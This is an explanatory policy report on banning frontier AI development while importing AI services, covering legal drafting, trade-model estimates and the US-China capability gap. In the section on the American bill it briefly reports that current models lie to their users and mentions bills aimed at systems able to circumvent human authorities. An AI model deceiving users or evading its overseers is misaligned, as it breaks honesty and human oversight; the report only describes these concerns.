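# Importing frontier AI services after a national ban on developing them

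## What would it mean to ban building frontier AI but keep using it?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2026 they include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and people use them to write software, draft documents, analyse data and run long tasks with little supervision. Some lawmakers and campaigners want to stop companies from building more powerful ones, mainly because they fear developers will lose control of a system that outperforms people at most kinds of thinking. A country could ban companies from building frontier AI on its territory but let its people and firms keep buying it from abroad.

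A development ban forbids training frontier models in the country but does not by itself forbid using them. A use ban also forbids running or offering such models there, including models built abroad.

### Training and inference

A frontier model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training is the computation that sets them. A developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model, and after each batch a program adjusts the parameters so that the model does slightly better. This takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Inference comes after training, when a computer uses the finished parameters to answer a user's request without changing them.

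A drafter can draw the legal line between training an AI, which changes its parameters, and prompting it, which does not. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, where they define a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

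Training and inference also differ in size. Developers count computation in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is that inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model with a trillion parameters would then need about 2 × 10^15 operations for a thousand-token answer. A training run of 10^25 operations, the threshold in one American bill, uses as much computation as five billion such answers. Stopping inference would therefore require a regulator to look for billions of small jobs rather than a few very large training projects.

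Training and running AI models use the same chips, so a moratorium on AI data centres, like the one in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would restrict domestic use as well as training. A ban on development alone therefore needs a more targeted method. Scher and colleagues would allow clusters of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) only in monitored facilities, where inspectors would check whether the chips are training new models or running old ones. They expect to need inspectors on site at first, and hope for tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips later.

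They limit controls to training, partly because controls on inference would be more invasive. But they add that governments would have to control inference too once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, or that could substantially automate AI development. This matters a good deal for imports because a country with a purely national ban has no say over whether a foreign developer trains such a model.

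### Three ways to import a model

The simplest import is a hosted service. The supplier keeps the model's parameters on computers it controls abroad, and customers reach the model by subscription or through a software interface. They send prompts, files and payment abroad and receive answers, along with commands to their own systems if the model works as an agent. The importing country needs little beyond good network connections, and its firms can use a new model as soon as the supplier makes it available to them.

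A country that banned building frontier AI but kept using it would have to import it as a service, and the law has been slow to treat this as trade. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that American export doctrine had not generally counted foreign remote access to US software services as an export. That changed in June 2026, when the Commerce Department required a licence for foreign access to two of Anthropic's models.

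Alternatively, a supplier can place its model in data centres inside the importing country, either its own or a local cloud company's. The parameters then cross the border once for each version, but the supplier keeps them secret from customers. Prompts and answers can stay in the country, while the supplier receives licence fees and sends updates. Most countries would also have to import the chips. The MIRI Technical Governance Team points out that American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the vast majority of AI chips, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all the processors.

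Governments of producer countries can place export controls on model parameters. In January 2025 the Biden administration did so for closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and sorted foreign countries into three tiers of access. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect. Importing parameters is also awkward for a country with a development ban, because running the models domestically requires large clusters of AI chips that could also be used for the training it forbids.

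A customer can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model without the developer. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced an open-weight model called Kimi K3 in July 2026, with 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the file is about 2.8 terabytes and fits on a single hard drive, though running the model takes far more equipment. After the download, no more money or data has to cross the border. However, the developer may choose not to publish the next version, and open models also have other limits.

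A plain development ban permits all of these. They differ in what the importing country must own and in how much of the arrangement a foreign company or government can later undo.

### Who supplies frontier AI

The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power that companies use to develop and run frontier systems, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. These two are the producer countries, and nearly all others are already importing countries, even without a ban on development.

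The gap is hard to close. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that staying at the frontier costs 2 to 3.5 times as much each year as it did the year before, which compounds to a factor of 8 to 43 over three years. They conclude that small and middle powers can realistically retain inference, deployment, data and governance, but that only a handful of states can train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

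In most countries, a ban on developing frontier AI would change little at first, because nobody there is developing it. It could still limit a country later, because one of the remedies Woodward and Rogoyski recommend is for countries to pool their capability regionally, and a member with a ban could not host a joint frontier training project. In the United States or China, the same ban would shut down an existing industry.

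### How existing proposals treat foreign models

The proposal closest to a development ban with imports is an American bill, though the resemblance may be unintentional. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 in the House) in September 2026. Sanders and Casar write in their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that no person or entity may "develop or deploy" superintelligence. For "advanced" AI, a lower category, they write only of pausing development. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that a system counts as advanced if its training took 10^25 operations or more, and that the pause would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and rules in place.

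The summary does not mention foreign models. Taken literally, it would let an American company subscribe to an advanced Chinese model during the pause but not train its own.

That opening would narrow when the pause ended. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would then need a charter from the department, Stan reports, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, adds that advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. Both rules would presumably apply to a foreign supplier, since it sells and deploys its systems in the country even if it builds nothing there. The conditions would require laboratories to open their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres, to the secretary of the department, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission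 to Train AI Models*. A Chinese developer seems unlikely to agree to that. Free importing could therefore give way to a licensing system whose terms few foreign suppliers can meet.

The definition of superintelligence matters even more to an importer, because the ban on that tier also covers use. The ban described in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the 3 September announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, covers systems that "surpass human intelligence". The later summary covers any system that matches human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. An official could apply that wording to models already on sale, or to their immediate successors.

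The bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the capacity to deceive humans among them, and Scher and colleagues observed in 2025 that current models already lie to their users despite their developers' best efforts. If that part of the bill applies to deployment, it would ban much of the current frontier, wherever the developers are based. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, which is true, but it could still cover many of them.

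Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. By November, after the Democrats had won a majority, Wilkins found that it was gaining support, though moderate Democrats were still undecided.

Britain, which is mostly an importer of frontier AI, also has a proposed ban. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* describes the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. The bill would make it a crime in Britain to develop systems able to neutralise or circumvent the human authorities responsible for them, and would curb the precursors to such systems. It would also require the government to seek a global ban on developing, deploying and operating them. Until that ban was agreed, building these systems would be illegal in Britain, but no international ban would cover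 their development or use. ControlAI's wider strategy also puts national laws before international institutions, so some countries would stop development before others. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers have asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government calls it the wrong approach.

MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22, and cap further training of existing models at 10^23. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 operations, would be too large to train under the treaty but too small to count as advanced under the American bill. Fixed thresholds also become outdated quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls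 threefold each year, so after two years a developer could match a 10^25 model with about 1.1 × 10^24 operations. The American bill, by Wilkins's account, would let the secretary change the threshold.

Members of the treaty could keep using existing models, but the MIRI team proposes that they ban imports of AI services from countries that have not joined. This is nearly the opposite of banning development while allowing imports. The team's stated reason is that foreign firms that skimp on safety could undercut firms inside the coalition. It also warns that a non-member may train a more capable model than any available to members, which would make inference itself more dangerous.

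A country can also ban the use of AI without banning its development. MeriTalk reports that the No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan American bill, would stop federal agencies from buying or using models from companies such as DeepSeek without special approval. The bill would not limit what American firms may build.

A ban that defines frontier AI by the number of computing operations used in training applies to the training, which happens in one place and then ends, while a ban that defines it by capability applies to the model wherever it is used. A legislature that wants to keep imports open would do better with the operations threshold. Otherwise, it would have to write an express exemption for use.

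### Cases a drafter has to settle

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data, for example so that it can handle a particular hospital's notes. Under MIRI's definition this is a training run, though usually a tiny one. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so fine-tuning a model of 100 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^20 operations, one seventeenth of the level where monitoring would begin.

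Laws that classify the whole system rather than each training run can treat minor fine-tuning as development. If "advanced" means any system whose training took 10^25 operations in total, a hospital that fine-tunes a foreign model trained with that much computation has arguably developed an advanced system, even though it added very little computation itself. Counting only the computation added at home avoids this, but lets a firm make a foreign model considerably more capable in small steps. Some suppliers also fine-tune models for customers on their own servers. The parameters then change abroad on the orders of someone at home, so the law has to specify whether the location of the servers or of the customer counts.

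Distillation is harder to catch. A firm puts a very large number of questions to a strong foreign model and trains its own model on the answers. Because the most compute-intensive training happened abroad, the firm can gain much of the foreign model's ability while keeping its own computation well below any threshold, so a limit on operations alone would not catch it. Scher and colleagues also propose a list of approved techniques for all training above 10^22 operations. Their definition of frontier methods includes data generation, so the authority could leave distillation off the list, but anyone could still use it below 10^22 operations.

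A ban that applies only within the country's territory would let a domestic company rent a data centre abroad, train there and sell the result back home. The country would then be importing from its own firm. Some of the profit might return, but the ban would have moved the training without preventing it. A ban could prevent this if it applied to the country's citizens and companies wherever they work. The MIRI team proposes "do-not-assist" duties, under which members' citizens and firms could not fund, host, supervise, teach or equip banned research anywhere in the world.

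A subscription to a foreign frontier model helps pay for training its successor. If "fund" is read broadly, the duty not to assist would therefore forbid purchases that the development ban is meant to allow. A drafter who wants to keep both the duty and the purchases would have to exempt ordinary customers explicitly.

### The policies to compare

The value of the import option depends on what one sets it against. Supporters of a ban will naturally compare it with a ban on both building and use, which makes importing look generous. Opponents will compare it with no ban at all, which makes every lost data centre a cost of the policy. Both comparisons are legitimate, and together they give a simple measure. Let Y be the country's income in some future year under each policy:

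share of the benefit kept = (Y with ban and imports − Y with ban on building and use) / (Y with no ban − Y with ban on building and use)

Suppose a country's income would be 110 with no ban, 108 if it banned building frontier AI but kept importing it, and 100 if it banned both building and use. These figures are invented. By importing, the country keeps 8 of the 10 points of income that AI adds, or 80 per cent. The other 2 points are the profits, wages and skills that leave with the industry, plus any extra that its customers pay foreign suppliers. One year's income does not include the risk of losing access or the exposure of data, so these have to be subtracted separately.

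At the bottom of the scale, a country that banned both building and use would still gain something from AI, through cheaper or better goods from countries that use it. At the top, a country with no ban does not necessarily lead the field. If it has no frontier developer and no prospect of one, it already has to import frontier AI, so the share of the gain it would keep under a ban on building is close to 100 per cent almost by definition. The measure is more informative for a country that produces frontier AI or might plausibly have come to do so. The share that country keeps depends on how much of the gain from AI arises where companies build the models and how much where people use them.

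## Do productivity gains come from building AI or from using it?

In two large trade models of AI's economic effects, most of the productivity gains come from using AI. A bank that uses AI to check loan applications faster becomes more productive wherever the model was trained. If that holds across the economy, a country that bans training but keeps importing AI gives up little of the productivity gain. The evidence is less conclusive than it looks, though, because one trade model leaves out the building of AI and the other assumes that the AI industry stays small.

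### From a faster task to a more productive sector

Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, estimate how much AI will raise incomes over ten years in the world's larger and richer economies. Four of the five economists work at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the fifth at Harvard's Growth Lab. They begin with a single sector in a single country:

sector productivity gain over ten years = gain on each task × share of tasks exposed to AI × rise in the share of firms using AI

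The estimated gain on each task comes from experiments that measured how much better people worked with an AI tool. Customer service agents became 14 per cent more productive and programmers up to 56 per cent. Filippucci and colleagues average the three most precise estimates to get 30 per cent. They leave out the largest effects, most of which were among programmers. They treat the gain as a rise in total factor productivity, meaning that a firm produces more with the same labour and equipment.

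A task counts as exposed if a 2023 language model would let a worker do it at least 50 per cent faster. On that measure, 52 per cent of tasks in information technology services are exposed and 48 per cent in finance, but only 10 to 20 per cent in construction, depending on the country. Filippucci and colleagues also use a wider measure, which adds tasks that could be sped up as much with extra software built around the model. Both measures probably understate exposure now, because 2026 models can do far more than 2023 models.

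Adoption is harder to measure. The economists count only firms that use AI regularly in their core business. In 2024, that was about 4 per cent of firms in the average OECD country. They assume that AI will spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few firms remain without it. Their slow, medium and fast scenarios are based on how earlier technologies spread in the United States. Ten years after easy-to-use versions appeared, electricity had reached 23 per cent of potential users, computers and the internet 40 per cent, and mobile phones 60 per cent.

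Take finance as an example, and suppose that the share of firms using AI rises by 40 percentage points:

0.30 × 0.48 × 0.40 = 0.0576

Finance would then produce about 5.8 per cent more after ten years with the same labour and equipment, or a little under 0.6 per cent a year. If adoption rose by only 10 points, the ten-year gain would be 1.4 per cent. The study's own central figures for sectors like finance are higher because its central scenario uses the wider measure of exposure.

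This equation doesn't depend on where the model comes from. A bank in Zurich and a bank in New York that use the same model equally well get the same gain. But relying on imports could lower any of the three terms. A weaker model would save less time and help with fewer tasks, and fewer firms would adopt an expensive or unreliable one.

Firms also have to do much of the work of adopting AI themselves, whether the model was built in their own country or abroad. Filippucci and colleagues expect that firms will need to invest heavily in data, skills and new ways of working before AI changes their core business, and they cite research from 2025 in which few firms had got beyond pilot projects.

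### What other countries' AI is worth

Firms trade with firms abroad, so the economists feed these sector gains into a model of world trade that covers 45 sectors in 76 countries and starts from 2019 data on what each sector buys from the others. Higher productivity in a sector lowers its prices. If British banks become more productive, a German carmaker that uses their services pays less for them, and its cars become slightly cheaper.

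Buyers switch towards whatever has become cheaper. Workers can move to other sectors within their country, but capital such as buildings and machines stays where it is. The economists recalculate prices and quantities in small steps until every market balances again. Then they compare each country's real income per person (income adjusted for the cost of living) before and after AI, and multiply the change by 1.5 to allow for the extra investment that higher productivity brings.

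In the central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to the growth of real income per person. The range is 0.03 to 0.4 points with slow adoption and 0.2 to 1.2 with fast adoption. Over ten years, an extra 0.95 points a year would leave a country about 10 per cent richer than it would have been without AI, and an extra 0.1 points about 1 per cent richer.

The United States is near the top of the range, but so are Luxembourg and Switzerland, which import their frontier models. They rank high because finance and other knowledge-intensive services make up a large share of their economies and their firms are well placed to adopt AI. Mexico and Colombia are near the bottom.

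Adoption rates explain more of the difference in countries' productivity gains from AI than their mix of sectors does. When Filippucci and colleagues assumed that every country adopted AI at the American rate, the estimated gain in labour productivity (output per worker) in the countries that benefit least rose from about 0.1 to about 0.7 percentage points a year. They did not need to assume that those countries had an AI industry.

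Part of each country's gain comes from productivity growth abroad, which makes imports cheaper. For example, imported software gets cheaper when an American company uses AI to write it. This foreign part is as much as half of the total gain in Central and Eastern Europe, and more than half in some Latin American countries, where the gains at home are small. The study counts the benefit of using imported AI as a domestic gain, because when a Polish firm uses an American model, the firm's own productivity rises.

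Filippucci and colleagues also estimated, for each country in turn, what would happen if it alone did not adopt AI. The median OECD country gained only about 0.03 percentage points a year, or 0.3 per cent of income after ten years. Its imports became cheaper, but foreign competitors also cut their prices, so its own producers lost sales at home and abroad. That loss cancelled nearly all the benefit in most countries. In Britain, which specialises in finance, and in Israel, which specialises in information technology, it came to about 0.2 points a year, roughly a quarter of what each would gain by adopting AI along with everyone else.

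In *Global trade linkages and the cross-country distribution of the gains from AI*, a short summary of the same research, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues warn that countries cannot "free ride" on foreign adoption. That warning is based on a scenario in which a country does not use AI at all. A country that banned only development would still let its banks, hospitals and software firms use foreign models, so the ordinary scenarios describe it better. The economists also call access to leading models, through low barriers to digital trade, a prerequisite for the gains from adoption.

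The scenario without adoption describes a country that bans both building and using AI, so it provides a baseline for measuring the benefit of importing. Suppose a country would gain 0.8 percentage points a year with AI and 0.03 without it. After ten years, the difference would be about 8 per cent of its income, which is roughly what it would keep by banning only development and letting its firms import AI.

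Filippucci and colleagues left out the production of AI, including its costs and any profits from it, so their study doesn't measure what a country loses by not building AI. They consider this reasonable as long as competition between suppliers passes the gains on to users through low prices, and they accept that strong and lasting monopolies would change that assessment. A ban on building AI with unrestricted imports costs nothing in their model only because of this omission, which hardly matters for Norway or Chile but excludes an entire industry in the United States.

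### Adding the AI industry

Economists at the World Trade Organization (WTO) did include the production of AI. In *Through the looking glass*, Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues (2025) model trade when firms hand over some tasks from workers to AI and AI also makes trade cheaper. A separate sector in the model, called AI services, covers both training and running AI models. It uses workers, capital, chips, electricity and data storage, and sells its output to the rest of the economy. The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025) gives fuller results from the same work.

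The simulations run to 2040 and compare gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, with and without AI. World GDP ends up 12 to 13 per cent higher with AI. The four scenarios differ in how far lagging countries catch up and in which areas.

| Scenario | GDP gain by 2040, AI exporters (%) | AI importers (%) | Low-income countries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries drift apart in technology | 13.8 | 10.7 | 7.6 |
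| Weaker countries improve digital infrastructure and policy | 13.0 | 11.5 | 11.0 |
| They also catch up in using AI | 13.6 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| They catch up in producing AI | 13.0 | 11.5 | 11.0 |

Catching up in the use of AI adds 1.5 percentage points to the importers' gain and more than 4 points to that of low-income countries. Catching up in production adds nothing for either group beyond the gains from better infrastructure and policy. The WTO concludes that a country can benefit from using AI without producing its own. Its economists argue that AI is easy to trade and that the industry is small compared with all the firms that use it.

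In *AI-as-a-Service*, Quach and Huang (2026) of the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office cite estimates by Bekkers and colleagues that the United States, China and Western Europe produce 62 per cent of AI output, and that imports could meet up to 78 per cent of AI demand in net-importing economies. These figures come from modelling because official trade statistics often do not record payments for AI separately. Despite this dependence on foreign suppliers, importing economies gain between 10.7 and 13 per cent of GDP in the WTO simulations.

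Exporters gain more than importers in every scenario, but the gap is 3.1 points when countries diverge and 0.6 points when importers catch up in using AI. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from how well countries use AI. The WTO also finds only a weak link between the size of a country's AI industry and its gain in income.

This is better evidence on the value of building AI than the OECD-Harvard model offers, but it concerns a slightly different case. The WTO economists modeled stronger AI production in countries that had little of it. A development ban in the United States would close an existing industry, and the loss may not equal the gain from starting one, especially if the established firms earn unusually high profits.

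The result also depends on the size of the AI industry. In the WTO simulations, AI services reach only about 2 per cent of total output by 2040. If AI did much more of people's work, users would spend far more on it, and it would matter much more which country received the money. The WTO acknowledges that if the sector grew more than it assumes, employment and real wages would fall for medium-skilled and high-skilled workers. Filippucci and colleagues mention that AI could match people at every cognitive task, which could make growth accelerate, but they do not model this. So both models are more useful for AI that helps people work than for AI that replaces them. This seriously limits their use here, because supporters of a ban expect developers to build AI that can replace people at most work.

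Economists also disagree widely about the total gain. The WTO reviews forecasts of the productivity growth that AI will bring, which range from about 0.07 percentage points a year, by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, to 3.4 per cent a year worldwide, in the consulting firm McKinsey's early-adoption scenario. This disagreement matters less for the share of the gain that an importer keeps, because a larger gain on each task benefits every user more, wherever the model was built.

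### Which countries use AI most

The countries that produce AI do not lead in using it, so a country does not have to build AI to use it widely. Quach and Huang reproduce estimates, based on Microsoft data, of the share of working-age adults who had used generative AI by March 2026. The world figure is about 18 per cent. Among the selected countries that Quach and Huang show, eleven rank above the United States: the United Arab Emirates, Singapore, Norway, Ireland, France, Spain, New Zealand, Britain, the Netherlands, Qatar and South Korea. Some of these have AI developers of their own, but Singapore, Norway, Ireland and New Zealand have no frontier developer.

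China, the other producer country, is below the world average in Microsoft's data, probably more because Microsoft captures less of the AI use there than because Chinese people use AI less. Filippucci and colleagues found several surveys in which adoption was around 50 per cent higher in China than in the United States. In the same surveys, adoption in India, which imports its frontier models, was similar to China's.

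The Microsoft figures count occasional and frequent users alike, so they measure how many people have tried AI, not how much work they do with it. Surveys of firms suggest that the difference matters. In 2024, about 14 per cent of European firms used AI for some purpose, compared with 9 per cent of American firms. About 3 per cent of European firms and 4 per cent of American firms used it in their core business. Fewer American firms may therefore use AI but use it more deeply, although the surveys ask different questions and cover different periods.

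Filippucci and colleagues tried to correct for those differences. They estimate that about 7 per cent of Irish firms use AI in their core business, the highest share in the OECD. Israel, South Korea and the United States are also among the leaders. The Irish figure may partly reflect the many American technology companies with offices there. They predicted the South Korean figure from national characteristics because no comparable survey existed. Israel is a better example because its statistical office surveyed firms.

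A country also gains more from wide use of AI when more of its people do work that AI can help with. Quach and Huang cite International Labour Organization estimates that generative AI could affect the work of 42.2 per cent of workers in Singapore but only 22.9 per cent across Southeast Asia. Singapore can expect a larger gain than its neighbours for that reason alone, and a ban on developing AI would not change the work its people do.

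These data show that a country does not have to train frontier models for its people and firms to use them widely. Training could still help. The United States might use AI even less if it had no AI industry, and Norway might use it even more if it had one.

### Europe and the computing boom

The history of computers suggests that being able to import a technology does not guarantee large productivity gains from it. Between 1995 and 2005, computers and communications technology added about 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States, according to research cited by Filippucci and colleagues. Over ten years, that amounts to 10 to 16 per cent more output per worker. The contribution was much smaller in most other OECD countries, particularly in Europe, although European firms could buy the same computers and much the same software.

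Filippucci and colleagues read a 2008 study by Bart van Ark, Mary O'Mahoney and Marcel Timmer as attributing the gap to slower adoption in Europe, including in services such as retail. An American supermarket chain bought its computers from another company, just as a European one did, so a domestic computer industry does not obviously explain why the American chain got more out of them. A more recent explanation is that strict labour rules made it harder for European firms to reorganise their work around computers.

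The comparison is not a clean test, because the United States was also a leading producer of chips and software, and part of the gap was in the digital industries themselves. That part could be evidence that building matters, and American retailers may also have learned from the technology firms around them. But Europe's weakness in retail shows how much a country can lose even with full access to a technology. A government that banned AI development and then made it hard for firms to reorganise around imported AI could repeat Europe's experience, and the ban would not be the only cause of the loss.

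### Does building AI teach a country to use it?

The best argument against treating building AI and using it as separate is that a country may need people who build AI in order to use it well. This argument draws on absorptive capacity, a term that the American management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal used around 1990 for a firm's ability to recognize useful outside knowledge, understand it and apply it. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows, so research both produces inventions and teaches the firm's staff enough to use other people's inventions.

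The same could be true of a country and AI. Engineers who have trained large models know where these models tend to fail, and some later join banks or hospitals, start companies or teach. If a country stopped training models, after some years it might have few people who could judge whether a foreign model was good enough for a hospital, or redesign a factory around it. The rise in adoption in the OECD-Harvard equation would then depend on building, and an importer would lose some of the gain that the equation seems to imply.

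Filippucci and colleagues found some evidence consistent with this when they used data from countries with good surveys to predict AI adoption in countries without them. Of the national characteristics they looked at, business spending on research and development (R&D) as a share of GDP was the strongest predictor. Their estimate implies that a country with twice the R&D share of another would have about 22 per cent more AI adoption, other things being equal. The number of data centres per person had no clear effect of its own, though they still recommend building data centres so that firms have fast and reliable access to models.

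But business R&D includes research on everything companies develop, such as medicines and car engines, and a ban on training frontier models would leave nearly all of it legal. Of the countries with usable surveys, only the United States trains frontier models, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training them. The finding is also only a correlation, and firms that like new technology may simply spend more on research and adopt AI sooner. It supports Cohen and Levinthal's general point that research helps with adoption, but gives little reason to think that the research has to be frontier AI training.

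The WTO says firms and workers also gain expertise by using AI, and firms that sell AI-enabled services learn from demanding foreign clients. It considers basic digital skills enough to use AI services, but says developing or adapting models takes advanced training in machine learning. A country that bans development would still need some people with that training to adapt models.

Local engineers can work on AI without a frontier laboratory, as Singapore shows. Developers there fine-tuned Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, on Singapore's law, including past court cases, to make a legal research tool called GPT-Legal. According to the WTO, this took far less time and money than developing many large proprietary models. A ban that counted such fine-tuning as development would remove one of the main ways local engineers can keep their skills.

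Trade might also help importers learn. A retailer that buys from a logistics company with good AI tools may copy those tools for its own stock control. Filippucci and colleagues modelled this by letting countries adopt AI faster if they buy a lot from countries that use it more. The effect made little difference when they based its strength on research into how patented ideas spread. When they made it about six times stronger, Mexico's gains tripled, and those of Chile, Costa Rica and Colombia rose by 40 to 90 per cent. They chose the stronger setting so that these countries would keep pace with the slowest adopters in the European Union. The larger gains therefore illustrate what fast learning would do, but they aren't evidence that countries learn that fast.

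A country probably needs a research base and some people who can adapt AI models, but it does not need to train frontier models itself. A carefully drafted ban could let Norway and Singapore keep everything they now rely on to use AI. The argument that using AI well depends on building it is harder to dismiss for the United States and China, where people move between AI laboratories and the firms that use their products. No country has closed a frontier AI industry, so there are no data on how much worse the country's other firms would become at using AI.

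## What could a leading AI producer still import after its own ban?

If Norway banned the training of frontier models, its people and firms could still buy the same models as before. American and Chinese companies would keep training them, because Norwegian customers bring in too little revenue to change the companies' plans. A ban in the United States would stop the companies that make the world's best models from training new ones. Americans could then import only what developers elsewhere could build.

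At the moment a ban takes effect, the difference comes down to a subtraction:

capability lost = best model in the world − best model from any other country

Norway would lose nothing by banning frontier AI development and importing the services instead. On paper the same is true of China, since the best models are American, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell to Chinese customers, so China could not in practice replace its own models with theirs. Only the United States would lose something even if it could import freely.

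### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model that led the index came from the United States. Chinese models reached a given score an average of seven months after the first American model did, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

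Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in November 2026, at 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a seven-month gap equals about 8 points.

The gap between Chinese and US models jumps with each release. Alibaba's July 2025 Qwen3 model scored slightly higher than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then four months old. In December, when Gemini 2.5 Pro was eight months old, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about the same as Qwen3. The commentator scaling01 therefore prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's scores and measure the distance between the lines, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

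In July 2026 Kimi K3 trailed the best Anthropic and OpenAI models then on sale overall, according to its developer's own announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put it at least four months behind and probably six. It had seemed to close the gap because it beat those models at front-end coding, building the parts of a website or app that users see, as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported.

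Other estimates are a little higher. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, rated DeepSeek V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI thinks the gap is widening, though The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites independent measurements that show it staying roughly constant. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. A lag of six to nine months is a reasonable estimate for the end of 2026.

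Models that far behind are still worth importing. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. American customers would probably also have a choice of suppliers. Gul counts three American companies at the frontier and a changing group of dozens in China in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026).

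### Supply in the years after a ban

A development ban leaves finished models legal, so Americans could keep using Claude Fable 5.2 after the ban. Even the best imports would add little until a Chinese model overtook it.

Suppose that Chinese models are nine months behind when the ban starts, which puts them at 163.5 on the index, and that American models would otherwise have kept improving by 14 points a year, from 174 to 216 after three years. What Americans could use by then depends on how fast Chinese developers improve their models:

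| After an American ban | A Chinese model overtakes Claude Fable 5.2 after | Best model available to Americans after three years | Distance behind the frontier without a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models gain 14 points a year | 9 months | 205.5 | 9 months |
| Chinese models gain 7 points a year | 18 months | 184.5 | 27 months |
| No imports | never | 174 | 36 months |

By importing, the United States would recover 75 per cent of the lost progress if Chinese developers kept up their pace, but only 25 per cent if their pace halved. This suggests that the speed of Chinese progress after the ban matters much more than the size of today's gap. However, these percentages measure progress in index points rather than income, and some work needs only a model from last year.

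That speed will probably fall. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists three American resources that have kept Chinese companies close to the frontier: Nvidia chips smuggled into China, Nvidia chips rented in data centres just outside it, and the answers of American models, which Chinese developers use for distillation. The American government and companies moved to block all three in November 2026. Even without such a block, an American ban would leave Chinese developers with no new American models to distil.

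China also has far less computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one of the country's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to measure the cooling equipment on each building in Inner Mongolia, worked out how much electricity the computers inside could use, and then estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales.

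Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, an American model from 2025, took roughly 5 × 10^26 operations. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed, a run of that size would take about six months at Horinger and about two weeks at Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

The national figures are similar. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. China is less short of buildings and electricity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds there, against 56 in the United States. China lacks chips, particularly the fast memory that goes into them. Epoch AI calculates that even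 if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of that memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

But a ban would also free American chips, money and staff to go elsewhere. Nvidia would lose many of its largest customers and press for permission to sell more in China. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

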